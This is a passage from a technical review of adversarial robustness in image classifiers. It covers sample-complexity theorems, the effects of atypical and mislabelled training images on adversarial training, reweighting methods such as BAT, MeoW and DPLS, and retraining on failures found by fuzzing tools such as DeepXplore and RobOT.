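- One labelled example (x, y) is enough for ordinary classification. The linear classifier that uses y·x as its weights has, with high probability, an error of at most 1%.
- Suppose an attacker may change every number by up to ε. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no learning algorithm of any kind does appreciably better than guessing. Its expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d).
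- Averaging y·x over about ε²√d examples gives weights with a robust error of at most 1%, for budgets up to ¼.

A numerical example shows where the gap comes from. Let d be 10,000, let every entry of θ be +1 or −1, and let σ be 5. A classifier built from one example gives new inputs an average score of 10,000 for the correct label, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so errors are very rare. But each weight is mostly noise from that single example, with an average absolute value of about 4.07. An attacker who can change each input value by up to 0.25 can therefore lower the score by 0.25 × 4.07 × 10,000, or about 10,200, which is more than the average score. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,400, and nearly every input is still classified correctly.

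In this case the gap is only between one example and four, but it grows with the square root of d. A full-size ImageNet picture has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so at the same budget the formula gives about seven times as many examples. The attacker in the proof doesn't need to see the model. If there are too few examples, the attacker can defeat every learning algorithm with the same fixed change per class, computed from the training data.

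Together with Feldman's result, this result suggests that a single training example may locate a subpopulation well enough for the model to label its ordinary members correctly, but leave so much noise in the weights that an attacker can reverse those labels. Clean accuracy on apple-like plates would then rise, while robust accuracy on them stayed near zero. Collecting 25 random examples of a subpopulation with a frequency of 1/50,000 means going through about 1.25 million pictures.

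Neither paper proves this combined claim. The Gaussian model has one cluster per class and no other data to learn from, whereas a real network may carry over some robustness from common plates to rare ones. The result also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second model in which every number is +1 or −1. Rounding each number back to +1 or −1 before classifying undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. In their experiments, a similar rounding step greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are almost purely black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy, which agrees with the Gaussian result.

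The extra examples may not all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as TRADES does. Only the accuracy part needs labels, so a developer can train for stability on unlabelled pictures. This saves labelling work, but rare subpopulations are just as rare in unlabelled data.

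### When adversarial training or more data does harm

Collecting more examples and training against attacks both sound harmless at worst. Several theorems describe conditions in which they are not.

In the strip example of Zhang and colleagues, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) constructs a problem without this conflict, in which one predictor is the best possible on both clean and attacked inputs and training cannot get stuck on a poor solution. Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy when data are limited, because it needs more samples to find that predictor.

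Min, Chen and Karbasi (2021), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied what happens to clean performance as the training set grows. They used two Gaussian clusters again, with a linear classifier whose weights have a maximum size. The outcome depends on how the budget ε compares with the signal, the distance of each class's centre from zero in each coordinate:

- When ε is well below the signal, more data always lowers the clean test loss.
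- When ε is just below the signal, the loss falls, then rises, then falls again as data accumulate. The proof assumes that all coordinates have the same ratio of signal to noise.
- When ε is at least as large as the signal, more data raises the loss beyond some sample size.

A case with one number per input shows how more data can reduce accuracy on clean data. The class centres are +1 and −1, the noise has standard deviation 2, and the attacker's budget is 1.2. The weight that adversarial training gives the input depends on m, the average of y·x over the training data. The weight is the maximum allowed if m is above 1.2 and zero if m lies between −1.2 and 1.2. With four examples, m exceeds 1.2 by chance about 42% of the time, and the model ends up with a useful weight. This happens about 16% of the time with 100 examples and practically never with 10,000, because m settles near its true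 value of 1. Training then sets the weight to zero and the model ignores its input, which is the right response to this attacker but makes the model useless on clean data.

This theorem uses a linear loss, which does not count errors, so Min and colleagues also built a toy problem that counts them. Its data points come in pairs, one from each class, facing each other across a straight line. If ε exceeds the distance between the two points in a pair, protecting one from attack means mislabelling the other. Every newly observed pair then adds an error, so more data always lowers clean accuracy. They do not expect the toy problem to resemble real data, and note that real attack budgets rarely exceed the signal. Chen, Min and colleagues had already proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) that more data can widen the gap in clean performance between adversarially trained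 and ordinary models.

These results concern clean performance, which developers might willingly give up for robustness. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, proved that robust accuracy itself can fall, even when the attack in training is the same as the attack in testing. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- Only one of the d numbers in an input carries information about the class. It equals +r/2 or −r/2, and the others are pure noise.
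- The attack is "directed", meaning that it spends its whole budget on the informative number. The budget is less than r/2, so the true class never changes.
- There are fewer than d − 1 training examples.
- The classifier is linear and separates the training data with the widest possible margin.

The robust error is then

Φ( −(r/2 − ε_train) / φ )

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, ε_train is the budget in training, and φ is a positive random quantity that does not depend on ε_train. A larger training budget therefore always makes robust error worse. With d = 1,000, 50 examples, r = 12, noise of standard deviation 1 and a budget of 4.5 in both training and testing, φ is around 3. The formula then gives a robust error of about 2% after ordinary training and about 31% after adversarial training.

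This happens because the attack makes the one informative number look less useful during training. With so few examples, some combination of the noise numbers also happens to separate the classes, and the classifier learns to rely on that instead. It becomes less sensitive to the attack but makes many more mistakes even without one.

The effect also appears in deep networks. Clarysse and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell waterbirds from landbirds while an attacker darkened or brightened the bird. Adversarial training raised robust error with fewer than about 200 training pictures and lowered it with more. In the 2022 version of the paper, they report the same pattern on small subsets of CIFAR-10, with an attack that covers a 2-by-2 square of pixels. The theorem does not cover the usual tiny changes across the whole picture. But a developer who has collected a handful of unusual failures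 may face visible attacks on the object itself, with only a few examples to learn from.

### Pockets or a vast region

Whether collecting a network's failures can help repair it also depends on how those failures are distributed among possible inputs. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. The paper likened its approach to hard-negative mining, an older practice of finding examples a model gets wrong and giving them more weight in training. If the pockets are few and isolated, a developer can find, label and fix them one by one.

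Their own experiments support this only in part. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and a pool of adversarial examples, part of which they kept replacing with new ones. The error on clean test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% when they only penalized large weights. This result doesn't measure error on adversarial inputs or show the effect of training on a fixed adversarial set. They also trained two networks on separate halves of the digits. Adversarial examples made for one network, with the perturbations enlarged to a standard size, caused 43% errors in the other, while random noise of the same size caused 2.7%. This transfer suggests that the pockets are not accidents of one training run.

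The paper ends by speculating that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable yet dense, like the rational numbers among the real numbers, so that one lies close to virtually every test input. If so, patching a model against one adversarial example would leave others nearby.

Salvatore and colleagues go further and describe a vast region. For a class such as "cat", they consider all possible images to which a network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9, and call this set the network's perceptual manifold. To sample from it, they start with an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in, using the participation ratio:

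(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

D is the number of colour values in an image, and each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. The table compares the networks' samples with real photographs of a class. CLIP is a model that matches images with written descriptions.

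| Network | Colour values per image | Ratio for the network's samples | Ratio for photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size pictures | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

Nearly all the samples look like noise to a person. For CLIP, a string of gibberish gave as high a ratio as "a photo of a bedroom". Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently assign exponentially more images to a class than people do. They call this "exponential misalignment" and argue that the region for "cat" fills so much of the space of images that every photograph of a dog lies close to it. If each dimension offered only two choices, 10 dimensions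 would give about a thousand images and 250 would give about 10⁷⁵, too many for any list to cover.

In a test of the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower ratios, and their regions lay further from random starting images. The few recognisable samples, such as horses and dogs, came from the most robust networks and from the classes with the lowest ratios.

The correlation is clear, but it does not show that a lower dimension causes robustness, since adversarial training may produce both. None of the 18 networks had been trained to lower the ratio directly. The "human" figures also describe only the photographs in a dataset, which are a small part of the images people would recognise as a cat. People would still recognise a cat in a photograph with a little random noise added, and such noise varies in every direction.

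In the strict mathematical sense, every network's region has all 3,072 dimensions, because a network's probabilities change continuously with the image, so any image above the 0.9 threshold is surrounded by a small zone of others that are also above it. The participation ratio instead measures how widely the samples spread. The samples started as random noise, which spreads in every direction, so when the path to the region is short, they stay close to where they started and the ratio is bound to be high. The ratio and the distance are therefore not independent evidence. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, avoids part of this problem and gives at least 500 dimensions for the ordinary network and about 20 for photographs.

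The supporting theory simplifies the region to a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space. In this model, the squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. But the largest change usually allowed in attacks on CIFAR-10 images has a squared length of only about 3. The model therefore explains why high-dimensional regions are closer, but not why they are close enough for an attack to succeed. The evidence that they are close enough comes from measured distances, which approach zero in the least robust networks.

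Even if the region is as vast as the measurements suggest, its size rules out only repairs that fix one input at a time. Training can do more, since a network that learns from 50,000 photographs can classify others it has never seen. Adversarial training also uses a finite number of examples, yet the most robust networks have a ratio of about 250 instead of 3,060. The value of a collected failure therefore depends on how many other inputs the network handles correctly after training on it. None of these theorems gives that number for a deep network.

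## Experiments with atypical images in adversarial training

Xu and colleagues ran several experiments on CIFAR-100 to test how much a network gains from fitting atypical images. They used adversarial training and measured clean and robust accuracy separately.

### What fitting atypical images teaches

A training image counted as atypical if its memorization value was above 0.15, which was true of about 40% of the training set. A test image counted as atypical if leaving one of those images out of training would lower an ordinary network's accuracy on it by more than 15 points. A ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet were then trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) against PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255.

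By the end of training, both networks labelled practically all the atypical training images correctly. When these images were attacked, ResNet-18 still got about 80% right and the WideResNet nearly 100%. On atypical test images, clean accuracy rose to about 40%, but robust accuracy stayed near 10% throughout training. So a network that has memorized a plate that looks like an apple, along with attacked copies of it, can recognise some similar plates but usually fails on attacked versions of them.

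Xu and colleagues explain this with a theorem by Schmidt and colleagues that robust classification can need many more examples than ordinary classification. A single image of an odd plate gives the model only one example of its subpopulation.

Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the difficulty of atypical images explains some of the shortfall, but not all of it. In the version of ResNet-18 with the best clean accuracy, clean accuracy on atypical test images was 40.1% and robust accuracy was 8.3%, so about a fifth of the correct answers stayed correct under attack. On typical test images the figures were 88.3% and 51.0%, so nearly three fifths did. One weakness is that the evidence comes from early and late epochs of the same training runs. It would be more direct to compare the robust accuracy of models trained with and without atypical images on the atypical test images.

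### Harm to typical images

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues varied the number of atypical images in the training set. They defined typical training images as those with a memorization value below 0.02, and trained networks on all of these plus none, 20% or all of the atypical ones. They then tested the networks on typical test images.

When adversarially trained without atypical images, ResNet-18 had 92% clean accuracy and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images. Including all the atypical images lowered these to 85% and 44%. In ordinary training, accuracy on typical images was slightly higher when the atypical images were included. Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, were in the same direction.

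This is surprising, because the atypical images add a lot of data and most of their labels are correct. Xu and colleagues blame images that resemble another class, such as the apple-like plate. An adversarially trained network has to rely on features that a small change cannot erase, and the plate shares these with apples, so learning it makes the two classes harder to tell apart. An ordinary network can presumably memorize the plate by some incidental detail without changing how it recognizes apples.

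As a check, they measured the average distance between a network's internal representations of typical images from different classes. In ResNet-18, it fell from 0.66 without atypical images to 0.59 with all of them, which fits the explanation. However, the formula printed in the paper gives similarity rather than distance, which would reverse the meaning. The formula is probably a mistake, since the text consistently treats larger values as more distinct, but the measurement is only modest support for the explanation.

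The typical test set also leaves out the images that atypical training data help most, so the seven-point loss there does not measure the net effect. Accuracy on the whole test set during standard adversarial training gives a better idea of it. Robust accuracy peaked at 27.4% around epoch 80, when clean accuracy was 56.9%. In the last epochs, after the network had fitted many more atypical images, clean accuracy reached 57.8% but robust accuracy had fallen to 21.9%.

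### Benign Adversarial Training

Xu and colleagues designed Benign Adversarial Training (BAT) to keep the useful atypical images and limit the influence of the harmful ones. At each training step, BAT computes PGD attacks as usual and then gives every attacked image a weight in the loss. The weight is 1 unless the image is atypical and the current network misclassifies its attacked copy. In that case it is

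w = exp(−α · q)

where q is the highest probability that the network gives to a wrong class, and α sets the strength of the effect. If the network is 80% sure that the attacked plate is an apple, the weight is about 0.45 with α = 1 and 0.20 with α = 2. Since q cannot exceed 1, the weight never falls below 0.37 or 0.14 respectively. BAT therefore downweights these images but never removes them.

BAT also adds a second loss term, which uses only typical images. This term trains the model to form similar internal representations for images of the same class and different ones for images of different classes.

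The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy is under PGD except in the last column.

| Training | Clean, all images | Robust, all images | Clean, atypical | Robust, atypical | AutoAttack, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, most robust version | 56.9% | 27.4% | 29.5% | 7.7% | 23.6% |
| Standard, best clean accuracy | 57.8% | 21.9% | 40.1% | 8.3% | 20.2% |
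| BAT, α = 1 | 59.5% | 27.3% | 36.3% | 8.7% | 24.3% |
| BAT, α = 2 | 59.3% | 27.4% | 33.1% | 7.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the most robust standard version, BAT had 2.6 points higher clean accuracy, practically the same robust accuracy under PGD, and 0.7 points higher accuracy under AutoAttack. With the WideResNet, clean accuracy rose slightly less, from 59.7% to 62.0%, but AutoAttack accuracy rose more, from 22.5% to 24.8%.

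BAT makes atypical images less harmful, but it does not make the network robust on them. Xu and colleagues also tested TRADES and two other variants of adversarial training, and none of the methods exceeded 11% robust accuracy on atypical test images. BAT also needs a memorization value for every training image before it starts, and estimating these for a new dataset would take a lot of computation.

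### Atypical and mislabelled images

A network cannot easily tell a plate that looks like an apple from an apple mislabelled "plate", because both look like apples and have the label "plate". The difference shows only in new data, where other apple-like plates will be labelled "plate" and ordinary apples will not.

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021), in *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?*, proved that memorizing wrong labels can make a classifier vulnerable even if it remains accurate on clean data. In a simple case of their theorem, the data fall into N equally common clusters of radius ρ, each with a single true class, and a share η of the training labels is wrong at random. Every cluster then contains at least one mislabelled training example, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training examples m satisfies

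m ≥ (N/η) · ln(N/δ)

With 100 equally likely clusters, 1% wrong labels and δ = 0.01, about 92,000 training examples are enough for every cluster to contain a mislabelled example with probability at least 99%. Points in the same cluster are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker who can perturb inputs by up to 2ρ can then move any input onto a mislabelled example. A classifier that fits all the training labels is wrong at those examples, so its robust error is 100%. Its clean error may still be close to zero, because its mistakes can be confined to those single points.

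Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove a related result for linear models with more parameters than training examples. In their setting, fitting noisy data leaves error on ordinary inputs low but always makes the model vulnerable to adversarial attacks, even when the true rule is robust.

When Sanyal and colleagues corrupted more of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10, the error of ordinary networks under attack rose sharply, while their error on clean images grew much more slowly. But the researchers note that real classifiers are far more vulnerable to attack than memorized label noise alone would make them.

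They also argue that adversarial training avoids fitting both mislabelled and atypical images. They gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training set. An ordinary network fitted every label, whereas an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were wrong. However, about 8,100 of the 60,000 training labels would have been wrong, so the adversarially trained network must have fitted most of them, around 7,100.

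Sanyal and colleagues compared how adversarially trained and ordinary networks handle atypical images. The training images that only the ordinary networks got right had higher memorization values than average. Correctly classifying a test image that the adversarially trained networks missed tended to depend heavily on one particular training image. This suggests that the usual loss of clean accuracy under adversarial training comes partly from not memorizing rare images.

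Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that their networks fitted nearly all the atypical images by the end of training. The two results are compatible if networks fit such images late, because the outcome then depends on the network's size and when training stops. Atypical images may also not account for all the harm Xu and colleagues measured. They regard CIFAR-100 as having few or no wrong labels, but Feldman and Zhang found mislabelled pictures among those with high memorization values.

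Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested how much correct labels on hard images help. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. Hard images in this sense partly overlap with atypical ones. The researchers then trained networks on the full set, on a set with random labels for the 5,000 hardest images, and on a set without those images.

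| The 5,000 hardest images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 86.82% | 46.07% |
| Random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |
| Removed | 85.99% | 48.81% |

In this experiment, labelling the atypical images correctly rather than randomly raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points but robust accuracy by only 0.4 points. Removing the images altogether gave the best robustness. TRADES gave a similar pattern.

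### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then falls while accuracy on the training images keeps rising, a pattern called robust overfitting. It usually begins shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments to the weights. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.74% at its best to 41.84% at the end of training, while clean accuracy rose from 83.75% to 84.82%.

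Dong and colleagues argue that robustness falls when the network starts to memorize overconfident labels. Standard "one-hot" labels assign a probability of 100% to the correct class and zero to all others. This may be reasonable for a clear photograph of a cat, but it is less reasonable for an unclear one that an attack has pushed towards "dog". The label "cat" is still correct, unlike the wrong labels that Sanyal and colleagues studied, but complete confidence in it is not justified.

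Large networks have the capacity to fit atypical images during adversarial training. In one experiment, a network trained with TRADES fitted adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images with completely random labels almost perfectly, although PGD training failed to do so.

Two findings support the explanation. Robust overfitting did not occur with small attack budgets, for which one-hot labels are more appropriate. The same images also tended to be hard for two networks trained from different random starting weights, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so the difficulty comes from the images rather than from one training run.

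Dong and colleagues kept a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalized departures from it. The penalty discourages sudden jumps in confidence on images that the network has long classified with low confidence. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 50.59% and was 49.62% at the end of training. A different method, which filters out images with suspect labels, peaked at 49.60% and ended at 48.49%. Dong and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy to the loss of training data.

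Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence that hard images are involved. In their runs, robust accuracy on test images began to fall just as the network began to fit the hard training images. Removing the 10,000 hardest images from CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

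They also trained networks on only hard images, which is close to training on a collection of failures alone, as a developer might. With ordinary training, the 10,000 hardest images were nearly as useful as the 10,000 easiest, giving 77.60% clean accuracy compared with 78.46%. With adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 8/255, the easiest images gave 61.63% clean and 39.56% robust accuracy, while the hardest gave 19.92% and 8.68%. Random guessing among the ten classes would be right 10% of the time. At a budget of 2/255, robust accuracy rose to 22.54% with the hardest images and 62.00% with the easiest.

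The case for deleting hard images is weaker than it appears from these figures. The benefit peaked when Lee and colleagues removed about 20% of the data, and the best share to remove varied with the attack budget. Some classes also contain far more hard images than others, so removing the hardest images in the whole dataset shrinks those classes the most. When Lee and colleagues trained with TRADES, removing the hardest 10% overall raised robust accuracy by 0.56 points, but removing the hardest 10% of each class raised it by only 0.14 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training less on difficult classes rather than from removing atypical images from every class.

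Lee and colleagues also prove, in a simplified linear model, that adding hard images lowers robust accuracy. This result depends mostly on their assumption that hard images contain no feature that both withstands an attack and carries over to new images. Under that assumption, the network cannot learn anything from a hard image that would help it classify other images under attack.

### Removing, downweighting or keeping atypical images

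Later methods mostly try to keep the contribution of atypical images to clean accuracy while reducing their cost in robustness.

Zhang, Hong and Zhao (2023), in *Memorization Weights for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, treat the clean and attacked copies of an image differently. Their method, MeoW, doesn't need memorization values. During training it builds a list of 2,048 prototypes, which are internal representations that stand for common kinds of image. The further an image's representation is from the nearest prototype, the more atypical the image is. If d is this distance, the weights are

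- exp(−d/10) for the attacked copy
- exp(d/10) for the clean copy.

For example, at a distance of 5, the attacked copy gets a weight of 0.61 and the clean copy gets 1.65. MeoW thus gives atypical images less weight where they seem to do harm and more weight where they help.

On CIFAR-10, MeoW raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a WideResNet from 52.51% to 53.92% with standard adversarial training, and from 53.00% to 55.60% with TRADES. Clean accuracy also rose in both cases. The TRADES comparison is fairer because standard adversarial training uses no clean images. Adding MeoW to it therefore also adds a clean loss term, which may explain some of the change.

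The same experiments show that a weak test can be misleading. GAIRAT, an earlier method, gives more weight to images near the boundary between classes, which is roughly the opposite of what MeoW does with attacked images. It raised robust accuracy under PGD from 55.72% to 57.46% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 52.51% to 41.39%, even though both attacks had the same budget and made the same kind of change. Xu and colleagues saw no such drop for GAIRAT on CIFAR-100, so the size of the drop seems to depend on the setting. MeoW did well under AutoAttack, but its developers left attacks that target its list of prototypes to future work.

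Ge, Li and colleagues, in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, keep every image but demand more robustness on some than on others. They rank images by the average probability that the network gives to the correct class under attack. Images with low averages tend to be odd or confusing, and those with high averages show their class clearly. In TRADES, the clean loss stays the same for all images, while the weight on stability, β, rises with an image's rank. For example, β might be 1 for the hardest image and 15 for the easiest, instead of the usual 6 for all.

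They arrived at this rule by changing the two loss terms separately for the hardest and easiest 30% of images. Requiring less stability on hard images raised clean accuracy more, and reduced robustness less, than doing the same on easy images. Requiring more stability worked better on easy images. These results agree with Xu and colleagues' finding that a network learns little transferable robustness from atypical images.

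Ge and colleagues plot the improvement for TRADES under PGD. They report AutoAttack results for methods that need less compute and generate each training attack in a single step. In these methods, they use smaller steps for hard images. This raised GradAlign's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 38.41% to 40.58% and slightly raised its clean accuracy. It also prevented a failure in FastAT, whose robustness can suddenly collapse to zero during training. Compared with the best FastAT model before the collapse, clean accuracy rose from 76.13% to 89.22%, but robust accuracy fell from 38.94% to 37.27%.

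Lee and colleagues also keep all the images, and change their labels. Their method, difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), gives the correct class a target probability of

1 − (1 − λ) · s

where s is the image's difficulty, from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest, and λ is the target for the hardest. With λ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the network aims for 100% confidence on the easiest image and 50% on the hardest, with the rest shared equally among the other nine classes. This addresses the problem that Dong and colleagues identified, since an ambiguous image no longer demands complete confidence.

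Lee and colleagues tested DPLS against adaptive auto attack (A3), a different attack from AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, DPLS raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03% with standard adversarial training and from 54.08% to 55.19% with TRADES. Softening all labels equally, by about the same average amount, made almost no difference, so the gain depends on which images get the softer labels.

The table compares the methods. The networks and datasets differ, so the changes within a row mean more than the differences between rows.

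| Method and baseline | Treatment of atypical or hard images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAT, standard training, CIFAR-100 | Downweights those misclassified under attack | 56.9% to 59.5% | 23.6% to 24.3% | AutoAttack |
| MeoW, TRADES, CIFAR-10 | Downweights attacked copies, upweights clean ones | 84.37% to 85.07% | 53.00% to 55.60% | AutoAttack |
| Ge and colleagues, GradAlign, CIFAR-10 | Keeps them, with weaker training attacks | 75.96% to 76.50% | 38.41% to 40.58% | AutoAttack |
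| DPLS, TRADES, CIFAR-10 | Keeps them, with softer labels | 85.66% to 85.36% | 54.08% to 55.19% | A3 |
| Removing the hardest 10%, TRADES, CIFAR-10 | Removes them | 85.66% to 84.07% | 54.08% to 54.64% | A3 |

Of the three CIFAR-10 methods that start from TRADES, removing atypical images lowers clean accuracy the most and improves robustness the least. The other methods improve robust accuracy by at most one to three percentage points. All these tests use small pixel changes, the kind the networks trained on, so they don't show whether the methods help against rotations, patches or other changes not seen in training.

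### Larger datasets

If atypical images do harm because each kind has too few examples, a much larger dataset might solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images for their CIFAR-10 record. If an image generator faithfully reproduced a subpopulation with a frequency of 1/50,000, about 6,000 of those images would belong to it. But a generator trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs may have been trained on only one such image, so it could produce near copies of that image or nothing like it.

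Lee and colleagues tested DPLS with a million extra images from a diffusion model. DPLS raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57.26% to 57.81%, a gain of 0.55 points, compared with 1.11 points for TRADES without extra images. DPLS also gained 0.55 points with another training method, adversarial weight perturbation, which used no extra images. The smaller gain may therefore reflect a stronger baseline with less room to improve, rather than an effect of the synthetic data itself.

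Some hard synthetic images also seem to do harm. Softening only the original images' labels raised robust accuracy by 0.09 points, while softening only the synthetic images' labels raised it by 0.36. MeoW also helped a network trained with additional data, raising its AutoAttack accuracy from 59.41% to 60.70%.

More data therefore raised robust accuracy, but treating atypical images differently still helped. These tests report only overall accuracy, and a million images is a small fraction of 300 million, so they don't show whether a dataset of the larger size would raise robust accuracy on atypical test images above the roughly 10% that Xu and colleagues found.

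## Experiments that retrain on inputs found by software testing

Test-driven retraining uses new inputs, whereas the experiments on atypical images used pictures already in a training set. Software tools find these new inputs by searching for a trained network's failures. Many of the tools work like fuzzers, programs that make many small changes to a valid input, called a seed, and check whether the software under test crashes. For an image classifier, the tools check for a wrong label instead of a crash.

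### The testing and retraining loop

*RobOT*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, describes a loop typical of this work. The loop starts with a network trained in the ordinary way.

1. A tool alters training images, within a perturbation budget, and keeps the versions that the network misclassifies.
2. A score selects some of these failures. Tools can produce far more than developers can use, and training on too many tends to lower clean accuracy.
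3. Each selected image keeps the label of its seed.
4. The developers add the images to the training data and train the network for some more epochs.
5. They measure accuracy on held-out adversarial examples and on clean images. If the network is not robust enough, they return to the first step with the retrained network.

Repeating the loop of testing and retraining many times comes close to adversarial training, because the testing tool searches each new version of the network for weaknesses. But most experiments in this field retrain only once, which amounts to training on a fixed adversarial set.

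The held-out examples in the last step are essential. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) explain in *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* that a neural network can memorize the failing inputs along with their labels, so passing the same tests again gives a false sense of robustness. In ordinary software, by contrast, passing a test that failed before is good evidence that a bug fix works.

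### Scores for choosing inputs

Pei and colleagues introduced the first of these scores, neuron coverage, with their tool DeepXplore. They modelled it on code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. A neuron is one of the network's internal units, and it outputs a number for each input. For a set of inputs T and a threshold t,

NC(T, t) = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (all neurons)

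Suppose a network has ten neurons. If one input activates neurons 1 and 2 and another activates neurons 2 and 3, the pair's coverage is 30%. A third input that activates only neuron 1 doesn't increase coverage, even if the network misclassifies it. Later versions of the score use the range of outputs each neuron had during training. Some divide that range into sections and count the sections reached, while others count the neurons whose output falls outside the range.

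Surprise adequacy compares the pattern of neuron outputs for a new input with the patterns for the training data. One version finds the nearest training pattern in the predicted class. It then divides the new input's distance to that pattern by the distance from that pattern to the nearest one in any other class. If these distances are 2 and 4, the surprise is 0.5. Another version estimates how common similar patterns are in the training data and treats an input as surprising if they are rare.

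DeepGini needs only the probabilities that the network gives to the classes. If p_c is the probability of class c, the score is

1 − Σ p_c²

With two classes and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5, the highest possible. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18, and 0.99 and 0.01 give about 0.02. DeepGini therefore selects the inputs with the least certain predictions. Softmax entropy, −Σ p_c log p_c, is similar and ranks two-class inputs in the same order.

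Low certainty is a reasonable sign of a possible error, but networks make some of their worst errors with high certainty. If a network is 99% sure that a plate is an apple, the image gets a DeepGini score of 0.02, the same as if the network were 99% sure and right.

RobOT uses a score called first-order loss (FOL), which estimates how much further an attacker could raise the loss. Let x₀ be the seed, x′ the altered image, ε the budget and g the gradient of the loss at x′. If the budget limits the change to each pixel, the score is

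FOL(x′) = ε · ‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x₀, g⟩

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g, and the angle brackets mean multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products. For an image with two pixels, a budget of 0.1 and a gradient of (3, −2), the score of the unaltered seed is 0.1 × 5 − 0 = 0.5. An attack that raises the first pixel by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1 uses up the budget. If the gradient has not changed, the score is now 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, because no further gain is possible within the budget.

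For budgets that limit the straight-line distance, Wang, Chen and colleagues use ε · ‖g‖₂, the budget times the length of the gradient. This formula lacks the second term because in their proof they measure the budget from the altered image, although it limits the distance from the seed. The formula therefore measures only how steep the loss is. If the gradient is the same, it gives 0.36 both for the seed and for an image altered by an attack that has used the whole budget.

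RobOT has two rules for selecting images by score. One picks half from the highest scores and half from the lowest, and the other samples evenly across the range of scores, so both mix strong and weak attacks.

### Gains from DeepXplore and RobOT

DeepXplore changes an input step by step so that several networks disagree about it and more of their neurons become active. Pei and colleagues added 100 of the resulting failures to a network's training data and reported that accuracy rose by up to 3%. Wang, Chen and colleagues point out that this and several similar evaluations measured accuracy on validation data, not robustness.

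They ran that missing comparison on networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. They measured robustness as accuracy on attacked images, half made with PGD and half with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Retraining on DeepXplore's failures improved robustness by 48.4% on average, compared with 31.2% for DLFuzz and 53.4% for ADAPT, two later coverage-guided tools.

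They then ran RobOT's own search tool and ADAPT for the same amount of time to generate failures. The table shows the gain in measured robustness, in percentage points, after retraining on tests generated in 20 minutes.

| Dataset | RobOT | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 68.0 | 54.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 69.0 | 27.2 |
| SVHN | 40.0 | 34.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.4 | 20.5 |
| Average | 51.1 | 34.2 |

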